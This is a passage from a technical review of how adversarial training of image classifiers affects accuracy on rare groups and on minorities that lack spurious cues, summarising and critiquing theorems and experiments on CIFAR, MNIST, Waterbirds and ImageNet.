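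With standard training, the networks classified every circle correctly, but the boundary often ran very close to a circle's edge. With adversarial training, they misclassified some of the smaller circles but left wider margins around the circles they classified correctly. A threshold of 1.5 produces the same pattern in the one-dimensional example.

The result is a picture of the decision regions, without error rates. It shows that adversarial training can misclassify small groups in exchange for wider margins, but not whether this was avoidable. If the misclassified circles lay within two perturbation radii of a circle with the other label, no classifier could have been robust on both. Otherwise, a better boundary existed that training didn't find. The rare groups are also the smaller circles, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of size.

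Experiments on real images also provide some evidence of competition. Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18 on the typical images of CIFAR-100, together with none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. Adding all the atypical images lowered clean accuracy on typical test images from 92% to 85%, and robust accuracy from 52% to 44%. They saw no such loss with standard training.

They suggest that the harmful images are the ones that look like another class. One CIFAR-100 "plate", for example, looks a lot like an apple, and a network that learns to label such images as plates will have trouble recognizing apples. But they added and removed atypical images at random, so this experiment doesn't show that the lookalikes caused the harm.

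They also compared the network's internal representations of typical images from different classes, and report that the average "cosine distance" fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical images. They take this to mean that the classes became more mixed. However, the formula they give is for cosine similarity, and a lower similarity would mean that the classes became less mixed, so this result is weak evidence for their claim.

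### Are real classes close enough to compete?

The plate and the apple look alike to a person, but an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly needs their pixel values to be close. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, using the largest difference in any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with values scaled from 0 to 1). Its datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

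| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Twice the usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

In every dataset, the closest two images from different classes are more than two perturbation radii apart. On CIFAR-10, they are more than three times that distance apart. Yang and colleagues excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. MNIST digits from different classes are far enough apart even at the radius of 0.3 that Sanyal and colleagues used.

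Yang and colleagues also prove that if every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}),$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible images of class $i$. An attacker can move an image at most $r$ away from its own class, and it will still be at least $r$ from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these tasks, and comes from current training methods. They were replying to earlier work that called the trade-off inevitable, partly on the basis of a constructed example in which the classes overlap.

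Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. They argue that any closer pairs must be uncommon, because none turned up in the test sets. That is reassuring for average accuracy, but less so for rare groups. If the training set contains one cassowary, its distance from the nearest non-bird is weak evidence of how close other cassowaries come. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every possible image of each class, and a learner lacks that knowledge for a rare group.

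Yang and colleagues' measurements also don't cover every experiment on rare groups. Their four datasets don't include CIFAR-100, the source of Xu and colleagues' main results. Sanyal and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and a gap of 0.212 in one pixel guarantees only that two images are at least 0.212 apart in that norm. Ruling out a conflict at their smaller radius of 0.25 would require a distance of 0.5, twice the radius. Most pairs of images differ in many pixels and are probably much further apart than 0.5, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure $\ell_2$ distances.

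Still, it seems unlikely that rare CIFAR-10 images lose accuracy at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius because their pixels are too close to those of another class. If learning them conflicts with learning typical images, the conflict probably comes from how the network learns to represent them. A network may represent the plate and the apple almost identically even though their pixels are far apart.

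### Confusion with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues' hypothesis about rare examples that a model doesn't fit starts from their theorem on wrong labels. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, any classifier that fits a training set with some wrong labels is vulnerable to attack, no matter how accurate it is on unaltered inputs.

The theorem concerns data that falls mostly into $k$ small balls of radius $\epsilon/2$, each containing only one class. The balls together hold at least a share $c_1$ of the data, and each ball $B$ holds at least $c_2/k$:

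$$\Pr\Big[x\in\bigcup_{j=1}^{k}B_j\Big]\ge c_1,\qquad \Pr[x\in B_j]\ge\frac{c_2}{k}\ \text{ for every } j.$$

Someone draws $m$ training examples and flips each label with probability $\eta$. If

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $m$ labels has a robust error of at least $c_1$ at radius $\epsilon$.

The proof has three steps.

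1. A training example lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/k$. The chance that this never happens in $m$ draws is at most $e^{-\eta c_2m/k}$, which is no more than $\delta/k$ for the stated $m$.
2. Adding up this chance over all $k$ balls gives at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ball contains a wrongly labelled training example.
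3. Any two points in a ball are at most $\epsilon$ apart. An attacker can therefore move any test input in the ball onto the wrongly labelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer because it fitted that label.

If 100 balls of equal weight hold 90% of the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 84,000 training examples are enough for a 95% chance that at least 90% of inputs are open to attack. The test error can still be zero, because a classifier could be right everywhere except exactly at the wrongly labelled points, which a new input would almost never match.

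Sanyal and colleagues saw something similar in their experiment with noisy copies of one "0" and one "1". They projected the network's representations onto two dimensions and found that most successful attacks had moved images close to mislabelled training images.

The result doesn't automatically extend to rare examples, because the third step of the proof requires a training example whose label differs from that of the test inputs around it. A wrong label in the middle of a class always meets this condition, but a correctly labelled cassowary meets it only if it lies within $\epsilon$ of images from another class. In the threshold example, fitting the unaltered rare point at 1 doesn't make the negatives at 0 vulnerable until the radius reaches 1. Adversarial training also involves fitting altered versions of the rare point, which creates a conflict once the radius reaches 0.5.

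Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, revisit the theorem and call its two assumptions, the dense balls and the single class in each, extremely strong. They prove a version without them. For any region $C$ that holds a share $\mu(C)$ of the data and that $N$ balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ can cover, a robust error of at least $\mu(C)/4$ follows once

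$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

However, $N$ can be enormous for images. They estimate that applying the result directly to MNIST at radius 0.2 would require more than $10^{784}$ images, whereas networks trained on 50,000 already show the effect. A better proof wouldn't remove this gap in general, because they construct data for which some classifier fits every wrong label and remains robust, even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on how networks fit a wrong label. They suggest that a network changes its answer over a wide region around the mislabeled point, and illustrate this with a simple constructed example.

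Paleka and Sanyal also show that wrong labels in rare groups can be nearly harmless. In their example, half of the data falls into a few common groups and half into many rare ones, with gaps between the groups. Suppose there are 10 common groups, 10,000 rare groups, and 1,000 training examples, 10% of them with wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly across the data, each common group gets about five, and an attacker who can move an input across its group can exploit them on nearly half of all inputs. If all 100 errors fall in rare groups, they expose at most 0.5% of the data, because each error affects at most one group and each rare group holds 0.005% of the data.

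One experiment used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, with error rates of about 9% and 40%. ResNet34 networks that fitted the human errors were more robust than networks that fitted the same number of uniformly random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The CIFAR-10 images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores than average, so human errors tend to fall on atypical images.

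This weakens the argument that leaving rare examples unfitted makes a network more robust. A learner may well confuse a rare example with a wrong label, but if the example is far from other classes, fitting it reduces robustness only slightly, whether the label is right or wrong. The random labels in Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST experiment were spread evenly over the dataset, and such errors harm robustness more than errors on isolated examples. Neither theorem implies that robust training must lose accuracy on an isolated rare group.

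### Too few images to learn robustness

A rare group might also have too few examples for any method to learn robustness from. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples a learner needs for clean and for robust accuracy. In their model, each input has $d$ features, and the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres:

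$$y\in\{-1,+1\},\qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2I).$$

The vector $\theta$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$, and the learner has to estimate it from $n$ examples. If the spread $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robustness, the learner needs many more. When $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$ and

$$n\ \le\ c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

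for some constant $c$, the expected robust error of every learning method is close to 50% or higher. A matching result shows that a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough. At a fixed radius, the need for data therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

The proof considers what a learner can know after $n$ examples. Its best estimate of $\theta$ is a vector $\bar z$, which is small when $n$ is small. If no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from new positive inputs and add it to new negative ones. To anyone who has seen only those $n$ examples, the two classes then look the same. This gives an explicit bound for any $n$:

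$$\text{expected robust error}\ \ge\ \frac12\,\Pr_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon\Big].$$

The table below applies the bound to training sets of one to five images, with $\sigma^2=20$ and 3,072 features, the number of colour values in a CIFAR image. It also includes a simple method that averages the training examples, after reversing the sign of the negative ones, and classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with that average. With one example, this method's clean accuracy is above 99%. The table gives the radius at and above which every possible method has an expected robust error of at least 47.5%, and the robust error of simple averaging at a smaller radius of 0.5.

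| Training images | Radius at which every method nearly fails | Robust error of averaging at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.55 | 68% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.93 | 28% |

With ten images, the error of averaging falls below 2%. With unlimited data, a learner could bring the robust error at radius 0.94 close to zero, so the failure with one image comes from a lack of data, not from overlapping classes. The radii are in the model's own units, where a typical feature differs by about 1.6 between the class centres, and they don't translate into pixel values.

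Xu and colleagues apply this argument to atypical images by treating each rare group as a separate small classification task with one or a few training images. The argument fits their finding that adversarially trained networks reach moderate clean accuracy on atypical test images but very little robust accuracy. It doesn't explain Sanyal and colleagues' claim that rare groups lose clean accuracy, because one example is enough for clean accuracy in the Gaussian model.

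The analogy between the Gaussian model and a neural network is also loose. A network with only one cassowary in its training set can still learn about feathers and beaks from thousands of other birds. These shared features might make the rare group easier to protect than it is in the Gaussian model.

Schmidt and colleagues show that the need for extra data depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every feature is either −1 or +1, and one example is enough for robustness at any radius below 1. The classifier rounds each altered feature back to −1 or +1 before using it. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. The added step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

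They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. They kept the classes balanced and drew the subsets at random, so these experiments measure the effect of shrinking the whole dataset rather than one group within it.

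If the cause is a scarcity of examples, better training can help only by using what the network learns from other images. In the Gaussian model there is nothing else to learn from, so the loss of robustness is unavoidable without more examples.

### Boundaries and representations

Even with enough data and well-separated classes, a network may learn a boundary that fits the training set but passes too close to some examples. Sanyal and colleagues construct a case in which the choice of representation determines whether this happens. The data lies in small discs along a diagonal in the plane. Discs centred on (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on have one label, and those centred on (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on have the other.

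A straight line between the two rows classifies everything correctly. But the discs have a radius of about 0.35, so the gap between the rows is at most 0.016. An attack of radius 0.02 therefore succeeds on some inputs. At radius 0.145, even the best line along a long row leaves about 14% of inputs open to attack.

A different rule rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number and checks whether their sum is even or odd. Its boundary looks like a staircase, and every disc lies well inside its own square. This parity rule has no clean errors and no robust errors at radius 0.145. Sanyal and colleagues point out that the parity rules are no more complex than straight lines by VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, even though the staircase looks more complicated than the line.

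A related example includes wrong labels. The data lies in short intervals around whole numbers, and the correct label depends on the parity of certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. A learner restricted to parity rules can't fit the wrong labels, so it follows the majority label in each interval and makes no errors, with or without an attack of radius below 0.25. A learner that can mark off arbitrary intervals can fit every wrong label and still have no test error, but at least 10% of inputs are then open to attack. With the parity representation, ignoring the wrong labels doesn't harm small groups, because the rule still correctly classifies an interval with few examples as long as most of that interval's labels are correct.

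The two examples show that a better boundary can exist, but not that real networks miss one for this reason, and neither contains a rare group that adversarial training sacrifices. There is some evidence that networks tend to learn simple boundaries. When Sanyal and colleagues used standard training on three small networks to classify coloured blobs in the plane, the boundaries were much simpler than those of a nearest-neighbour classifier and ran closer to the blobs. Adversarial training on the diagonal discs produced a more complex boundary with wider margins. Sanyal and colleagues dropped the preprint's sentences about simple boundaries from the abstract of the 2021 version, but they still conjecture there that poor representations are partly responsible for vulnerability.

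Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that training methods have room to improve. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, their adversarially trained network scored 99.8% on unaltered training images but only 83.5% on unaltered test images. That gap of 16.3 points compares with 6.2 points for standard training, and under attack the adversarially trained network's gap was 49.9 points. So the network could fit the training set robustly, but its boundary worked much less well on new images.

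Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. With the strongest TRADES penalty, clean accuracy barely changed, at 84.7%, and robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. With plain adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell slightly. A change in training can therefore improve both clean and robust accuracy at the same radius, at least on average. Yang and colleagues didn't report results for rare groups, and they note that overall test accuracy can hide errors on classes that make up very little of the data.

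## Does adversarial training hurt groups that lack their class's usual cues?

Ducks are usually photographed on water, so a network may learn to recognise them partly by the water and misclassify a duck on grass. The water is a spurious feature, and ducks on grass are a minority that lacks this usual cue. They still look like other ducks, whereas a cassowary is hard to classify because it looks unlike other birds.

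Researchers often study such minorities with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 56 of the 4,795 training images, according to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 642 such images in the test set, which is enough to measure accuracy on the group fairly well.

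A network has to learn something new to classify a cassowary, but to classify a duck on grass it only has to rely less on the background, because it has already learned what a duck looks like from the ducks on water. Memorising the 56 images would help little, for the reason Bayat and colleagues give. Memorisation scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of minority, so the "atypical" images in Xu and colleagues' experiments may well include both.

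Competition for margin can explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on cassowaries. For ducks on grass, the effect of adversarial training depends on whether it makes the network rely more or less on the background, which varies with the attack and the cue.

### Why the attack norm matters

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this question in a linear regression model. The input $X$ has several Gaussian features. The output $Y$ depends only on the core features and some noise, while the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. The model predicts $Y$ as a weighted sum of all the features, with weights $\theta$.

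If an attacker can change the input by at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the prediction can move by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The attacker always pushes in the direction that makes the existing error larger, so the loss for each example is

$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Averaging over the Gaussian data gives

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,$$

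where $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training therefore accepts a larger ordinary error in exchange for a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$, and the norm of the attack determines which weights count as small.

In this example, a model has one core feature and one cue that always has the same value as the core feature. Its predictions on unaltered inputs are the same whether it puts a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the prediction. In the last column, the cue is three times as large, so a third of the weight has the same effect.

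| Attack norm | What limits the attacker | Core feature only | Split evenly | Split evenly, larger cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | Root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

A model that uses the cue alongside the core feature makes an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker split a limited budget between the two. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so the cue offers no protection unless it is larger than the core feature. Real cues also predict the label less well than core features, so a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gains nothing from using a cue of ordinary size.

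Moayeri and colleagues checked this numerically with two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack radius. For large $\ell_1$ radii, the weights became nearly uniform, so this share approached 3/5, the proportion of features that were spurious. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the model used the spurious features only after the researchers scaled them up. When they then disrupted the correlation between core and spurious features, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

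The analysis assumes unlimited data and a clean separation between core and spurious features, and it doesn't include a minority group. It predicts how much a model will rely on a cue, and the harm to a group without the cue follows from that reliance.

### Backgrounds and ImageNet networks

To see whether image networks behave the same way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks that other researchers had published, each with a standard network of the same design. The 20 were ResNet18s and ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, with five radii for each norm, from 0.25 to 5 for $\ell_2$ and from 0.5/255 to 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$.

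One test used ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and has versions that replace each image's background with one from the same class or from a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions shows how much a network depends on the background. This difference was larger than the standard network's in nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations, but in only five of the ten trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The ResNet50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ radius lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, against 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

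On Waterbirds, the gap is the difference in accuracy between birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten networks trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations had a larger gap than the standard network, as did six of the ten trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. If $\ell_\infty$ training made no difference, about half of the networks would have a larger gap by chance, so six out of ten is weak evidence of harm. But the gaps tended to grow with the perturbation radius, which suggests that strong $\ell_\infty$ training may have some effect.

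The Waterbirds result is also only indirect evidence. Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet features fixed and trained only a final linear layer on Waterbirds, without attacks. The test therefore shows that adversarial training on ImageNet produces features that make a later classifier rely more on backgrounds, but not what happens to the 56 waterbirds on land when a network trains adversarially on Waterbirds itself. Moayeri and colleagues also pooled those birds with the landbirds on water, which are roughly three times as common in training.

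Another difficulty is that adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general. The ResNet50 with the largest $\ell_2$ radius classified 56.1% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard one. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on two harder datasets by accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was about the same for every network on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions that affect objects and backgrounds alike. It was lower for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. This supports the idea that these networks depend more on context, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects.

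Moayeri and colleagues also added noise separately to the object and to its surroundings. The $\ell_2$ networks became relatively less sensitive to noise on the object as the radius grew, on both datasets. The $\ell_\infty$ networks did so on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. They suggest that typical backgrounds differ less among a thousand narrow classes, so a smaller change can make one background resemble another. This explanation would fit their theory, but they didn't measure the scale of the cues.

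In some larger networks, $\ell_\infty$ training appeared to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Their theory can explain why such training might ignore a cue, but they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why this training would rely on the cue less than standard training does.

### When perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation. In their model each input has a core feature and a spurious one. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees in a share $\zeta$ of the training data. Each feature forms two Gaussian clouds, and its separability measures how far apart they are relative to their spread:

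$$m_i=\mu_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i,$$

where $\pm\mu_i$ are the centres of the clouds and $\Sigma_i$ is their covariance. The core feature has separability $m_1$ and the spurious one $m_2$.

The best linear classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight $\tau$. At $\tau=0$ it ignores the cue, and $\tau=1$ would be the right weight if the cue always agreed with the label. Its accuracy on a group is

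$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+a\,\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and $a$ is $+1$ if the cue agrees with the label and $-1$ if it conflicts. The table uses $m_1=1$ and $m_2=4$, so the cue is easier to separate than the core feature.

| Weight $\tau$ | Cue agrees | Cue conflicts | Average, 95% agreeing | Average, 50% agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
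| 1 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 24.0% | 94.6% | 61.1% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 50.0% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Halving the cue's weight from 0.5 to 0.25 raises accuracy on the conflicting group from 24% to 50% and lowers it on the agreeing group from 98.3% to 96.3%. If the cue holds in 95% of the data, average accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, so a small change in how a network trains could greatly change the minority's accuracy but hardly affect the average. Standard training keeps the cue because ignoring it would lower average accuracy by about ten points.

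Adversarial training recomputes its attacks as the weights change, which makes $\tau$ hard to derive. Wang and colleagues therefore analyse a simpler procedure, which trains two classifiers and alters the data only once, in between:

1. Fit a classifier to the unaltered data.
2. Use it to alter every training example once, in the direction that most reduces its margin.
3. Fit a new classifier to the altered data, and test it on unaltered data in which the cue agrees with the label half the time.

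An $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts the same amount $\epsilon$ from both features, measured in the direction of the label. With a spread of 1, the core feature averages $\sqrt{m_1}$ in that direction, and the cue averages $(2\zeta-1)\sqrt{m_2}$ because the conflicting examples cancel some of the agreeing ones. The smaller average loses a larger proportion of its value, and the new classifier tends to shift weight towards the feature with the larger average.

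The following table works through three cases with $\epsilon=0.1$, and gives accuracy on the unaltered conflicting group.

| $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Cue agrees in | $\tau$ before and after | Conflicting group before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% | 0.45 → 0.63 | 28% → 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 0.69 → 0.66 | 94.1% → 94.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 0.041 → 0.034 | 79.8% → 80.5% |

In the top row, the attack reduces the core average from 1 to 0.9 (10%) and the cue average from 1.8 to 1.7 (about 6%). The classifier relies more on the cue and does worse on the minority. In the other two rows, the attack reduces the cue average by a larger percentage than the core average, and the classifier does slightly better on the minority.

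Wang and colleagues find the same pattern over a wide range of separabilities, at a smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.01. When the cue is easier to separate and the bias is severe, adversarial training with either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks lowers accuracy on the balanced test data. Training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks can raise that accuracy when the bias is moderate, or when the bias is severe but the core feature is easier to separate.

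They found no consistent gain from $\ell_2$ attacks. An $\ell_2$ attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so if the classifier relies mainly on the core feature, the attack mostly damages that feature. This makes the cue relatively more useful to the classifier, much as in Moayeri and colleagues' regression model.

These gains may not help a rare group much. In the moderate case above, the minority makes up 40% of the data. For a group of 5% to gain, the core feature has to be the easier one to separate, and then the minority does well even without an attack. At least in these examples, the perturbation does the most harm where the minority already does worst.

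Wang and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. They trained linear classifiers on two-dimensional Gaussian features and compared the simpler procedure with adversarial training that recomputes the attack at every step. The patterns matched, so the simplification seems sound for this model. They note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so it is difficult to predict which case a set of photographs falls into.

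### Small cues and large cues in images

In images, we can at least compare the size of a cue with the perturbation radius. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a faint random pattern to every CIFAR-10 training image, using one pattern per class and changing no colour value by more than 8/255. They then tested the networks on ordinary images without the patterns.

A standard ResNet-18 scored 10.1%, about chance for ten classes, so it had apparently learned almost nothing but the patterns. An adversarially trained ResNet-18, with a radius of 8/255, scored 84.6%, nearly the same as the 85.2% it scored after training on images without the patterns. Training with random noise of the same size reached only 27.6%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the alterations adversarially.

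This is strong evidence that $\ell_\infty$ training can remove a cue small enough for the attacker to erase. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a similar result in a toy model. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 features that an attack could easily disrupt, even in settings where standard training kept every feature.

A cue too large to erase can have the opposite effect. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. Either half is enough to predict the label. Standard networks use only the digit, which is simpler, so randomising the digits reduces their accuracy to chance.

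Ordinary adversarial training doesn't correct this. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 over the whole image, three kinds of network scored between 49.2% and 51.6% on images with randomised digits, where guessing scores about 50%. Yang and colleagues' measurements showed that MNIST digits are far enough apart to withstand this radius. But it is nearly ten times the usual radius for CIFAR-10 and can ruin the photograph, so the digit is the more reliable feature under attack.

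Tao and colleagues changed the attack so that it could alter only the digit, by up to 1, the full range of pixel values. The same three kinds of network then scored between 88.6% and 91.2% with randomised digits. On ordinary MNIST-CIFAR images, their accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 90%, because they no longer relied on the digit, the easier cue.

This remedy requires knowing where the cue is, which is simple when it fills half the image and much harder when it is the water behind a duck. Both experiments also used training sets in which the cue always matched the class, so they show which cues adversarial training removes, but not how it treats a few training examples that contradict a cue.

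Natural backgrounds are probably more like the digit than like the faint pattern, since turning water into grass requires large changes to many pixels. In another example of a robust cue, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times a radius of 8/255. The tint usually indicated which half of the classes an image came from. Standard networks withstood attacks better when the tint was more reliable, as long as it remained so at test time. Adversarial training may therefore encourage a network to use such a cue, making it less accurate on images where the cue is wrong.

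### Photographs with labelled contexts

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained whole networks adversarially on datasets with known cues. Colored MNIST contains coloured digits, and how strongly colour correlates with the label varies between parts of the dataset. NICO contains photographs of objects in labelled contexts, such as "on grass". In both, the relation between cue and label changes between training and test.

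| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | NICO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.5 ± 0.3% | 72.1 ± 1.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57.9 ± 0.4% | 70.5 ± 0.7% |
| One shared perturbation per context | 68.4 ± 2.0% | 72.6 ± 1.7% |

Ordinary adversarial training did slightly worse than standard training on both datasets, though the difference on NICO is within the reported variation. Xin and colleagues took the standard results from other papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. They also measured average accuracy on data where the relation between cue and label had changed, and this average could hide a larger loss for images whose cue is missing or misleading.

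The last row comes from the paper's own method, in which the attacker must use the same perturbation for every training image from one context. Such a perturbation can't target individual objects, so it mostly affects what the images share, which is often the background. The method raised accuracy by about ten points on Colored MNIST but barely changed it on the real photographs. It also needs context labels, as do many group-based training objectives.

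Standard networks also rely on context. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used an adversarially robust network to find misleading cues in ImageNet, and collected real photographs that show the cue without the object. These cues strongly influenced every network it tested that had trained only on the standard ImageNet classes, which suggests that the problem comes more from the training data than from the training method. For the duck on grass, adversarial training probably worsens a weakness that standard networks already have, and does so more under $\ell_2$ attacks than under $\ell_\infty$ ones.

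Adversarially training a whole network on Waterbirds, with each norm and several radii, would answer the question more directly than the fixed features or the average accuracies do. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so a ten-point drop in accuracy on that group would be easy to detect even if average accuracy barely changed.

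## Does changing the weight of rare examples help?

Adversarial training normally gives every training image the same weight in the loss. Giving rare images more weight might help a network learn them, but it might also make the network worse on typical images. Researchers have therefore tried both lowering the weight of rare images and raising the weight of images that are easy to attack or that the network gets wrong, many of which are rare.

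### What rare images cost and contribute

The main evidence for lowering the weight of rare examples is Xu and colleagues' removal experiment on CIFAR-100. Training on the atypical images lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy on typical images by seven or eight percentage points, but slightly raised a standard network's.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because adversarially trained networks rely more on features that are meaningful to people. A standard network can memorise the label of the plate that looks like an apple without changing how it recognises apples, while an adversarially trained network also learns the plate's visible features and then confuses them with those of apples. The timing of changes in their "cosine distance" between classes fits this account. The distance kept rising throughout standard training, but in adversarial training it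 began to fall around epoch 100, when the network was fitting many more atypical images. However, the doubt about the formula for this distance applies here too.

The experiment may also overstate the harm in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues built the training sets from images with memorisation scores below 0.02 or above 0.15, and apparently left out the images in between. Atypical images therefore made up a larger share of the largest set than of CIFAR-100.

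Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on the whole test set. They ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then removed either the 10,000 misclassified most often or the 10,000 misclassified least often.

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
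| All images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hardest images raised clean accuracy by about 2.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 1.6 points. These images are probably mostly atypical, because Li and colleagues report that this kind of difficulty ranking correlates closely (0.85) with one based on how often networks correctly classify an image left out of their training set.

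Few of the hardest images can have wrong labels, because a standard network trained only on the 10,000 hardest reached 77.6% test accuracy, close to the 78.5% from training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images alone failed, with 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, against 61.6% and 39.6% for the easiest. Lee and colleagues also gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images and trained adversarially on the full set. Clean accuracy fell, but robust accuracy hardly changed. Correct labels on hard images therefore seem to matter for clean accuracy but very little for robustness, so any method that gives these images less weight risks lowering clean accuracy.

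### Lowering the weight of lookalikes

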